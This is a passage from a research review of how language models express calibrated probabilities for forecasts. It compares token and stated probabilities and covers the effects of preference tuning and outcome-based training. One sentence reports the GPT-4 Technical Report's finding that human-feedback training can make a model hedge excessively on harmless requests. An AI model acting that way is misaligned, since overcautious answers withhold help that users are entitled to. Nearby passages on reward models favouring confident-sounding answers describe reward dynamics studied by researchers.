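| Claude 2 | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.131 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.135 |
| Claude 1 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.199 |

A single stated number was only modestly better than the sampled share, and for Claude 1 it was slightly worse. The large improvement came from asking for four guesses, each with a probability, and using the most likely one. Tian and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

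Stated numbers kept their advantage when Tian and colleagues rescaled every method with one fitted parameter. The single stated number then had a lower ECE than the sampled share for all five models on all three sets of questions. But with Llama 2, the sampled share was better at separating right answers from wrong ones on the trivia and science questions.

### Why newer studies disagree

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found the opposite in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice exam questions, using a base version of each and a tuned version with and without the usual chat format. In all 18 cases, the True-or-False token probability had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the stated percentage. For tuned models in chat format, the token probability had an ECE of 0.113 and the stated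 percentage 0.414 for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.194 and 0.676 for Qwen3 30B.

The studies disagree partly because their designs differ. Tian and colleagues scored a model's confidence in the answer it had chosen, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had each model rate all four options separately, three of which are always wrong. An ECE of 0.676 therefore suggests that Qwen3 stated high confidence in nearly every option, which resembles an extreme Yes bias more than ordinary overconfidence.

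The same study found that models give an answer higher confidence when the prompt presents it as their own, so neither token probabilities nor stated percentages are a neutral measure of the information a model has. On average, the True token's probability was 16 percentage points higher than when the prompt attributed the same answer to the user, and the stated percentage was 18 points higher.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found a more general reason for the disagreement. They tested five open-weight models on four sets of factual questions, for 20 combinations. They kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probability. For answers of several tokens, they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so an answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores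 √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

After a bare question, the average token score was 0.149, and it was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, it was 0.732, and it was above the accuracy in all 20. The same answers could therefore look underconfident or overconfident depending on the prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the prompt also changed whether token scores or stated confidence was better calibrated. Discrimination, the chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, was 57% after the bare question and 76% after the original prompt, compared with 70% for stated confidence.

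Most of the shift came from the instructions in the prompt, even between prompts that did not ask for confidence. A Yes-or-No forecast avoids the problem of multi-token answers, but the probability of "Yes" still depends on the prompt's wording. Studies that report token probabilities without the exact prompt are therefore hard to compare with others.

How a study scores invalid responses can also bias its comparison. In preliminary experiments, *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) found token probabilities consistently better calibrated than stated ones. But it counted any response without a valid answer and number as a wrong answer with full confidence, which penalizes stated probabilities for formatting errors. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found the opposite when a model judged which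 of two responses was better. Over 490 pairs, the average calibration error across bins was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities.

### Unknown facts and open outcomes

These factual questions have fixed answers, so any uncertainty comes from what the model doesn't know, and a perfect model would always give 100% to the right answer. A future event can remain uncertain even for a forecaster who knows everything that anyone could know today. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. Most real forecasting questions involve both. In an election forecast, for example, the model may not have seen the latest poll, and the race may also be close.

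Extreme probabilities cause less calibration error when the answers are usually right. Suppose a model always gives 99% to its chosen answer. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.04 if it is right on 95% of quiz questions, but 0.29 if it is right on 70% of forecasting questions.

When an outcome is still undecided, asking "Yes or No?" is also different from asking how likely it is. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the best answer is always No. Even a model with the correct odds could therefore give "No" a token probability near 100%, and counting its answers over many samples would put the chance of a six near 0% instead of the correct 17%. Base models may be less prone to this error because they are trained to match how often each continuation appears in text, while preference tuning favors the best-liked answer.

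Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 models on outcomes that the given information does not determine. They gave each model a few facts about a person from US Census data, such as age and occupation, and asked, for example, whether the person's income was above $50,000. People with the same listed characteristics have different incomes, so even a perfect model would often give probabilities well away from 0% and 100%.

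When Cruz and colleagues read the probabilities that models assigned to multiple-choice answers, base models were underconfident and tuned models were overconfident. Asking the tuned models to state a number substantially improved their calibration but slightly weakened their discrimination. This is better evidence about forecasting than a trivia quiz, although the outcomes were already in the data and not in the future. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports a similar result for opinion surveys, citing Meister and colleagues (2025), who found that the opinion distributions that models stated in words were closer to those of real populations than distributions taken from token probabilities.

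Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, tested models on a task closer to forecasting. They showed models the beginning of real conversations and asked how each would end, such as whether a negotiation would lead to a deal or whether a dispute between Wikipedia editors would lead to a personal attack. For the tuned version of Llama 2 70B, the stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.250, the same as always saying 50%. The probability of the token "yes" scored 0.661, far worse.

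Most of that difference came from miscalibration. After Sicilia and colleagues adjusted both kinds of forecast with a formula fitted to about 250 conversations, the scores were 0.220 for stated probabilities and 0.229 for token probabilities. The adjusted token probabilities were still slightly worse than always forecasting the average outcome. The conversations had also ended before the models made their forecasts, and some may have been in the training data.

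### Tests on real events

Dai and colleagues compared the methods on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the knowledge cutoff of every model tested. For three open-weight models, they collected a stated probability, the average of ten stated probabilities, and the relative probability of the tokens "Yes" and "No".

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, average of ten | ECE, token | Brier, stated | Brier, average of ten | Brier, token |
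|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.099 | 0.265 | 0.157 | 0.151 | 0.265 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.230 | 0.158 | 0.143 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.148 | 0.220 | 0.185 | 0.169 | 0.222 |

The token probabilities had by far the worst ECE for Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-32B, and a clearly worse one for Qwen3-8B. With this many questions spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.025, so chance can't explain these gaps. Llama 3.3's token Brier score is also worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 50%.

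Dai and colleagues attribute the result to the reasoning that the models wrote before choosing Yes or No, and their figures support this explanation. If every forecast is exactly 0% or 100%, the Brier score and the ECE both equal the share of wrong forecasts. For the token probabilities, the two measures are nearly equal (both are 0.265 for Llama 3.3, for example), and both are close to the share of questions that each model got wrong (27%, 24% and 23%). So nearly all the token probabilities must have been close to 0% or 100%.

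Token probabilities and stated numbers discriminated about equally well between events that happened and events that didn't, although the token probabilities were badly distorted. With Llama 3.3, an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that didn't about 66% of the time with either method. Because the models wrote their reasoning first, the test does not show how well calibrated a Yes-or-No token would be directly after the question. It also includes none of the strongest commercial models.

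Yang and colleagues tested stronger models on their subset of 100 events, but did not use token probabilities. They asked five models each question ten times and used the share of Yes answers as the forecast. Every model's Brier score was worse with this method than with a single stated probability, by between 0.052 (Grok 4) and 0.074 (GPT-5). The effect on calibration was mixed. GPT-5's ECE rose from 0.020 to 0.071 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.036 to 0.110, while Llama 4 Scout's fell from 0.153 to 0.129.

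Having only ten samples explains less than half of the loss in Brier score. If a model would answer Yes a share *s* of the time in the long run, sampling noise adds *s*(1 − *s*)/10, at most 0.025, to the expected score. A more likely reason is that, as in the die example, a model that gives an event a 30% chance may answer No all ten times. The prompts also included market prices, which a model can copy into a stated probability but not into a Yes or No. When Yang and colleagues asked for a confidence with each answer and weighted the answers by it, the Brier scores improved but were still worse than those of the stated probabilities.

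Two other studies use real events, but neither shows which probabilities are better calibrated. In *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, Soru and Marshall (2025) used GPT-4o's token probabilities to average over the numbers it might state. On 72 events, their system had a Brier score of 0.186, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. But the system also searched for news and trends and recalibrated its forecasts with a formula fitted to other events, so the improvement may have little to do with the averaging.

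Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared stated and token confidence in six small models, three of them trained to reason. They used 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item, and found that neither measure was clearly better. Their token measure averages the probabilities of all the tokens in the response, so it depends on how predictable the wording is as well as on the forecast. As with their FORECAST benchmark, they scored the models against the Metaculus crowd instead of outcomes, so the comparison does not test calibration.

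## What does preference tuning do to calibration?

Tuning a language model toward answers that people prefer usually makes it overconfident on exam questions, but the effect on forecasts of real events is much less clear. Some forecasting researchers blame tuning for the opposite error, probabilities that are too close to 50%. Both claims could be true because they concern different numbers, but hardly anyone has tested a base model and its tuned version on the same future events.

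### Exam questions before and after tuning

The best-known comparison, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023), covers only one model and one kind of question. OpenAI tested the base and tuned versions of GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and used the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D as the model's confidence in each option. It described the base model as "highly calibrated" and found that tuning made calibration significantly worse.

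Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made the same comparison on MMLU with the six pairs of base and tuned models described earlier. The table shows their average results. They gave the plain prompt to both the base and tuned models, which separates the effect of tuning from that of the chat format.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
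| Tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

According to the paper, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points, tripling the ECE. The chat format added another 2.74 points to the ECE. The effect of tuning varied greatly between models. With the plain prompt, tuning raised the ECE from 0.057 to 0.080 for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 0.062 to 0.384 for Gemma 3 4B.

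According to the paper, these scores cover the probabilities of all four options, but some are too high for that to be true. The tuned Gemma 3 4B chose the right option 57% of the time, so its Brier score over all four options could be at most 0.36, but the reported score is 0.381. The scores make more sense if they cover only the model's confidence in its chosen answer. In that case, Gemma was about 95% confident on average and wrong on 43% of the questions.

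The models' stated probabilities were also less well calibrated after tuning. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a separate percentage for each option, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models, 0.55 for the tuned models with the plain prompt and 0.61 for the tuned models in chat format. High ECEs on this test mostly reflect high confidence in wrong options.

Tuning improves some models' calibration on some tasks. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight pairs of base and tuned models on sorting messages by what the user wants. The tuned version had a higher ECE in five pairs and a lower one in three. Tuning lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.173 to 0.066. It also lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.396 to 0.329, although it had raised that model's ECE on MMLU from 0.066 to 0.118. The base version of Llama was already badly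 calibrated on the sorting task, which left less room for tuning to make it worse.

Tuning also doesn't seem to erase a model's knowledge of base rates, which any forecaster needs. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models' knowledge of real-world distributions. In all five pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model did at least as well overall.

### How rewards sharpen probabilities

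There is a mathematical reason to expect tuning to make token probabilities more extreme. In a common form of preference tuning, the model receives a reward for each response and a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. Let *p*₀(*y*) be the original probability of response *y*, *p*(*y*) the new probability and *r*(*y*) the reward. Training tries to maximize

Σ *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − *β* Σ *p*(*y*) ln(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)).

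The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for this. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. The derivative with respect to *p*(*y*), which is *r*(*y*) − *β* ln(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) − *β*, must therefore be the same for every response. Solving for *p*(*y*) gives

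*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*).

For two possible answers, this multiplies the old odds by exp(reward difference/*β*). Suppose the base model gives one answer 60% and the other 40%, so the odds are 1.5. If the first answer's reward is higher by 1 and *β* is 0.5, the new odds are 1.5 × *e*² = 11.1, and the answer's probability rises to 92%. With a *β* of 2, which keeps the model closer to the original, it rises only to 71%. If the second answer's reward were higher by 1 and *β* were 0.5, the first answer's probability would fall to 17%.

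Sharpening can happen even when the reward is unbiased. Suppose a perfectly calibrated base model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The answers then have expected rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and training raises the first answer's probability to 69% if *β* is 0.5, and to 92% if *β* is 0.1. Always choosing the likelier answer gives a higher expected reward than choosing it 60% of the time. After such training, the token probability reflects how often the model would choose an answer rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

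An early experiment fits this explanation. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with human feedback looked very miscalibrated, which they attributed to training that concentrates probability on the most rewarded behavior. Dividing the model's logits by a temperature of 2.5, the same value on every test, largely corrected the miscalibration. With two possible answers, this lowers a probability of 99% to 86%.

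Under this formula, a single temperature can restore the original probabilities if an answer's reward advantage is proportional to its original logit. Tuning then multiplies every logit by the same number, and dividing by that number reverses the change. If the reward depends on something else, such as tone or length, no single temperature can undo the change. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix.

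### Rewards for sounding confident

In practice, rewards do depend on tone. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this with pairs of responses, one better than the other. They added a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high score, even when the response was the worse of its pair.

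The same paper provides better evidence about preference tuning than the exam comparisons do. Preference-tuned models have usually also been trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), so comparing them with base models measures the combined effect of both stages. Leng and colleagues compared models that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning with versions that had also gone through preference tuning. They asked both to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on commonsense questions. The models without preference tuning used a wide range of scores, while the preference-tuned versions mostly gave scores near the top.

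*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a similar change in how models express confidence in words. Base models and models with only supervised fine-tuning used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while models trained with human feedback used more expressions of certainty. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. The human raters also didn't favor certainty, but they marked down doubt. Preference tuning may therefore discourage expressions of doubt more than it encourages expressions of certainty.

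Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. In PPO-M, they train the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on the better response of a pair and low confidence on the worse one. PPO-C keeps the existing reward model but changes how training uses it. It removes the stated confidence *s* (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), scores the answer alone to get *r*, and compares *r* with a running average *r̄* of recent scores. The final reward is

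*r* + 2(*r* − *r̄*)(*s* − 0.5).

An answer that scores 1 above average thus gains 0.8 if the model stated 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it stated 10%. These effects are reversed for an answer that scores 1 below average.

Across six sets of questions, models trained with either method had lower ECEs than models trained the standard way, with similar or better accuracy. On a set of school math problems, for example, PPO-M lowered the ECE of a Llama 3 model by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

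However, the PPO-C reward is not a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't favor honest probabilities. It is linear in *s*, so when an answer's expected score is even slightly above average, stating 100% maximizes the expected reward. The penalty for moving away from the original model may prevent this. The reward also depends on the reward model's score for the answer, which may not match whether the answer is correct.

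### Does tuning make forecasts hedge?

Forecasting researchers often complain of the opposite problem, underconfidence. *AIA Forecaster* reports that models give forecasts such as 60% for events with a true probability of about 85%, and names reinforcement learning from human feedback as the "likely" cause. The GPT-4-based system in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rarely gave very low probabilities, and the researchers suspected that safety training had taught it to hedge.

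The calibration curve of Halawi and colleagues' system did show some underconfidence. Events that it put near 0% happened less often than forecast, and events near 100% happened more often. But the system had several features that could cause this without any help from safety training:

- Its final forecast was an average of six forecasts, after dropping the most extreme ones.
- Its prompt told the model to check whether it was overconfident or underconfident and to consider how often similar events had happened.
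- Three of the six forecasts came from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained on forecasts averaged with those of human crowds. They had also left out any forecast more than 15 points from the crowd's, specifically to avoid overconfidence.

The paper compares its system with what it calls "base models" and finds them less well calibrated. These are chat models such as GPT-4 without the extra training on forecasts, so the comparison doesn't show how well calibrated models are before preference tuning. *AIA Forecaster* also averages ten forecasts for each question. Making the average more extreme improves it, but that doesn't show that the individual forecasts were too cautious.

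Still, tuning could cause hedging and sharpen token probabilities at the same time. A forecast such as "60%" is text, and training raises the probability of whichever text earns the most reward. Suppose the table shows a base model's probabilities of writing "60%", "75%" or "90%" as its forecast for some event, and raters prefer cautious forecasts. The last column applies the formula above with a *β* of 0.5.

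| Stated forecast | Probability of writing it, before | Reward | Probability of writing it, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 1 | 62% |
| 75% | 40% | 0.5 | 30% |
| 90% | 30% | 0 | 8% |

After preference tuning, the average stated forecast falls from 75% to 67%, which is closer to 50%. This hedging is a change in the forecast the model favors. The tuning also sharpens the model's distribution over possible responses, so it now writes one particular number 62% of the time. If raters preferred bold forecasts, the same training would push the stated number toward 90%.

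Whether real reward models score bold forecasts higher than cautious ones is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence above suggests that they do. Leng and colleagues found that preference tuning raises stated confidence, and *Relying on the Unreliable* found that raters dislike expressions of doubt. These findings may not apply to event forecasts, however, because the studies measured a model's confidence in an answer it had already given. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own, and a model that only states the chance of an event has no earlier answer. A model might therefore be cautious about events even if it is overconfident about its own answers.

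That reply is plausible, but no one seems to have tested it, and the results on real events don't show general hedging. The five models on KalshiBench had all been tuned, and all were more confident than accurate when they forecast without news. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that training with human feedback can make a model hedge excessively, but it is describing overcautious answers to harmless requests rather than probabilities too close to 50%.

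In the earlier results on US Census data and those of Tian and colleagues, tuned models mostly did better when asked for a number, which fits the distinction between token probabilities and stated numbers. But neither result shows that tuning pulled the stated numbers toward 50%. Showing that would require stated numbers from the same models before tuning.

### Base and tuned models on forecasts

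The most direct comparison on real questions is small and hard to interpret. Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of OLMo models on FORECAST, their benchmark of Metaculus questions. The tuned version of OLMo-7B answered 65% of 188 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the base version 21%. The tuned version of OLMo-2-7B answered 59% of 145 questions correctly, and the base version 51%. The tuned versions also had better (lower) confidence scores, 0.38 against 0.82 for the first pair and 0.41 against 0.44 for the second.

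Random guessing would be right about half the time, so a base model that is right on only 21% of yes-or-no questions has probably failed to follow the task or to give usable answers. The tuned models also received an extra line of instructions. For both reasons, the large improvement for OLMo-7B may have little to do with forecasting ability. The difference in accuracy for the second pair is little more than one standard error, and Yuan and colleagues caution that the gains may not be statistically robust. Even a reliable difference would not have shown which version was better calibrated, because FORECAST doesn't score confidence against outcomes.

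A larger experiment suggests the opposite, but it uses artificial data. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 the first 60 values of a series and had them continue it for up to 210 more. In 100 series, a simulated epidemic grew exponentially and then declined after a public-health intervention, but the first 60 values covered only the growth. Another 100 series followed a straight line. Each model continued every series ten times, which gave a range of possible values for each future step.

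Merrill and colleagues scored these ranges with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold ("Will the value be above 100?", "Will it be above 101?" and so on). Lower scores are better. The table compares the tuned versions' scores with the base versions' at the 210th step.

| Model | Series | Median score, tuned ÷ base | Series where tuning made the score at least 10 times worse |
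|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Epidemic | 1.2 | 41% |
| 405B | Epidemic | 34 | 63% |
| 70B | Straight line | 1.2 | 0% |
| 405B | Straight line | 1.0 | 0% |

For the smaller model, tuning barely affected the typical epidemic forecast but made many forecasts far worse. For the larger model, it made the typical forecast worse too. At the 16th step, tuning had not yet made any of the epidemic forecasts ten times worse. The tuned models seem to have put more probability on continued growth, as we would expect from sharpening if growth was already the most likely continuation.

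The result does not show that tuned models are worse calibrated in general. Every epidemic in the test eventually declined, and the prompt contained only numbers, without saying that they described an epidemic. A model that predicted continued growth was bound to do badly, even if growth continues in most series of this kind. Because the growth was exponential, a small difference in the assumed rate also becomes an enormous error after 210 steps. Merrill and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the other tuning stages, since Meta has not released the intermediate versions. They also had to prompt the models to simply continue the numbers, because base models don't reliably follow instructions, and tuned models may be less suited to that format.

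Only one comparison covers many pairs of models and uses stated probabilities, but its scenarios are invented, so there are no outcomes to check the forecasts against. Cho and Koshiyama asked 11 pairs of untuned and tuned models for the probabilities of success and failure in these scenarios. The amount by which the two probabilities add up to more than 100% measures Yes bias. Tuning lowered the total in all five Qwen pairs and, slightly, in the one Mistral pair. It raised the total in all four Llama pairs and the one Gemma pair.

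These changes were often large. Before tuning, Qwen3-14B's answers were about eight points too high on average, and afterward they had almost no bias. Llama 3.1 70B's answers went from about 1.5 points too low to six points too high. The total moved closer to 100% in five of the 11 pairs and further away in six. Two of those six were Qwen pairs, although Cho and Koshiyama describe tuning as reducing the bias in all five Qwen pairs.

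Some of the base models' results are also unreliable, because the two largest Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time and the Mistral one only 11%. Even so, the consistent difference between Qwen and Llama suggests that the effect of tuning depends on how a developer does it. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Qwen's rewards put more weight on truthfulness and Llama's on helpfulness, but they have not tested this.

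The claims that preference tuning makes forecasts of real events worse calibrated and that it makes them hedge therefore rest mainly on inference from exam questions and other tasks. A proper test would give the same few hundred resolved questions to a model before and after preference tuning, collect both token probabilities and stated probabilities, and compare them with the outcomes. Outside researchers can do this only with open-weight models whose developers also release the versions from before preference tuning. Developers could do it with their strongest models, but they rarely publish anything on calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

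## Does training on resolved outcomes produce calibrated forecasts?

Developers can reward a model for probabilities that are close to what happened, rather than for answers that people like, as preference tuning does. In most published tests, this outcome-based training lowers a model's expected calibration error (ECE) by 30–70%, and small models trained this way are often better calibrated than much larger ones. But forecasting companies ran many of these tests on their own models. In an independent test, one trained model was worse calibrated than the original on questions from a different platform.

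### From old questions to rewards

Training on resolved outcomes requires questions that now have known answers the model hasn't seen. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated way to produce them. A language model uses news articles published up to a certain date to write yes-or-no questions about what will happen next. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then reads later articles and records the outcomes. The model being trained sees only the earlier articles.

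For each question, the model writes several separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability. Software scores every forecast against the outcome and subtracts the group's average from each score. Training then makes the reasoning behind forecasts that scored better than average more likely and the rest less likely. If the model forecasts 40%, 60%, 70% and 90% and the event happens, the squared errors are 0.36, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01. Their average is 0.155, so training makes the reasoning that led to 70% and 90% more likely.

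Whether training on resolved outcomes produces calibrated forecasts depends on the reward. The table shows the average value of two rewards for an event with a true chance of 70%. The first is 1 if the forecast is on the correct side of 50% and 0 otherwise, and the second is the negative Brier score.

| Stated probability | Average reward, correct side only | Average Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.70 | −0.220 |
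| 70% | 0.70 | −0.210 |
| 90% | 0.70 | −0.250 |
| 99% | 0.70 | −0.294 |

When an event has a 70% chance of happening, the first reward does not favor a forecast of 70% over one of 99%. The expected Brier reward is highest at 70%, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* that a proper scoring rule isn't enough if the training algorithm distorts the scores. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average score from each forecast's score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group of two forecasts, 70% and 99%, the one closer to the outcome therefore always gets +1 and the other −1. If the event has a 70% chance of happening, the 99% forecast averages +0.4, so training favors it. Without the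 division, its average under the Brier score is −0.04, because it loses much more when the event doesn't happen than it gains when it does.

The experiment shows the same effect. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. In one case, the model reasoned that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1." Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, although some answers mixed English with Chinese or turned into gibberish.

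An earlier method has a similar weakness. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger collected 12,100 Polymarket questions and had two small models, Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, produce alternative forecasts. They ranked the forecasts by how close they were to the outcome and trained the models to prefer the higher-ranked ones. The ranking shows which forecast was closer but not by how much. When the true chance is 70%, it therefore also usually favors a forecast of 99% over one of 70%.

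### Rewards for open-ended answers

A question such as "Who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine?" has no fixed list of answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model called OpenForecaster-8B to give one answer and the probability *q* that it is right. Their version of the Brier reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance *r* of being right, the average reward is

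*r*(1 − (1 − *q*)²) − (1 − *r*)*q*² = 2*rq* − *q*².

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals the chance *r* that the answer is right, where it equals *r*². A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns at most 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero for giving no real answer. A model trained with this reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

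Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for every right answer. This raises the average reward for the same guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on *q*, so the model still does best by stating the true probability. When they rewarded only right answers, the model's confidence became so unreliable that it would have scored better by always stating zero.

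### Results from forecasting companies

Lightning Rod Labs, which sells forecasting models, produced all the results in the next table, in one case with academic co-authors. The arrows point from the original model to the trained one.

| Trained model | Training questions | Test | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model from *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* | 110,000 | Backtest, 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
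| Future-as-Label 32B | 5,120 | Backtest, 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| Future-as-Label 32B | 5,120 | Backtest, 500 generated questions | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 |
| Foresight-32B | Under 10,000 | Live, 251 Polymarket questions | 0.253 → 0.199 | 0.192 → 0.060 |

The first model started as a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It was better calibrated than OpenAI's much larger o1, which had an ECE of 0.093 and a Brier score of 0.202 on the same questions. Its final forecasts combined seven attempts per question, which may have helped. But a version trained on only 10,000 questions, without combining attempts, had an ECE of 0.067 and a Brier score of 0.199.

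*Future-as-Label* separately tested the effect of combining forecasts. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained Qwen3-32B slightly raised its ECE on both sets of questions, so combining forecasts can't explain the trained model's improvement. The trained model also did better than Qwen3-235B, which is seven times its size and had an ECE of 0.191 on the Metaculus questions.

In the live test described in *Foresight-32B Beats Frontier LLMs on Live Polymarket Predictions*, Lightning Rod Labs collected all the forecasts on July 25, 2025 and scored them a month later. The models did not see market prices. Foresight-32B's ECE of 0.060 is about what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average on 251 questions, and the fall from 0.192 is too large to be chance. The advantage over OpenAI's o3 is much less certain. The model card, *Foresight-32B*, lists an ECE of 0.078 and a Brier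 score of 0.205 for o3. Because all the forecasts came from one day, a few related events could have affected many of the questions.

Later versions improved more in accuracy than in calibration. Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight V4* reports a backtest on Polymarket questions from early 2026 in which V4 had a better Brier score than V3 (0.163 against 0.171) but a slightly worse ECE (0.065 against 0.057). Both were better calibrated than GPT-5.4 (ECE 0.098) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.135). According to Lightning Rod Labs' *How We Built the Number 1 AI Forecaster*, V3 also reached first place on Prophet Arena. University researchers run Prophet Arena, so the ranking is more independent evidence of good forecasting, though not of calibration in particular.

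Mantic, another forecasting company, trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions with a Brier reward. Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports a backtest on questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The backtest used a log score rescaled so that forecasting 50% on every question earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. This is equivalent to a drop from 0.43 to 0.38 in the average log penalty used earlier. Mantic gives no Brier score or ECE, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from calibration.

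Another concern is that Mantic's training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, well past the test period. Mantic says the test questions were not in the training set, but news supplied with later training questions could still have revealed some test outcomes. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2025 experiment by testing only on forecasts made after the last training question had resolved.

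Without Mantic's research summaries and tools for building a probability distribution, the gain from training was only about 3 points instead of 7.

### One outcome carries little information

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model can forecast either 70% or 90%. If the event happens, the Brier reward is 0.08 higher for the 90% forecast. If it doesn't, the reward is 0.32 higher for the 70% forecast. Training therefore moves the model in the wrong direction on 70% of such questions, and the correct forecast earns a higher reward only on average, by 0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04.

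The difference between the two rewards has a standard deviation of 0.18. The average advantage of the correct forecast reaches two standard errors after about 84 similar, independent questions. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, note that many events have few close parallels, which makes the noise harder to average out. They also warn that a model can earn rewards on simple yes-or-no questions without reasoning well.

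Training on market prices instead of resolved outcomes reduces noise, because a price of 70% is more informative than a single Yes, but the model also learns the market's errors. *We Should Be Scaling RL on Forecasting* reports switching from Polymarket prices to real outcomes for this reason, although prices had made training more stable.

Good questions are also scarce. *Curating the Future* (2026), the conference version of the OpenForecaster paper, notes that existing questions are skewed toward topics popular on prediction markets. Chandak and colleagues instead generated questions from about 248,000 news articles, but over 40% of the questions they initially selected contained the answer. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions gave better results than training on 30,000 with only the leaked answers removed.

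Training on the same questions repeatedly works less well than training on new ones, because the model can memorize the outcomes. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues found severe overfitting when they repeated questions, so they used each one once. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a training guide, trains on 1,024 questions twice, with 32 forecasts per question each time, and reports that most of the improvement comes in the first pass. This quick improvement suggests that the model may be learning a general adjustment to its probabilities more than new knowledge about the world.

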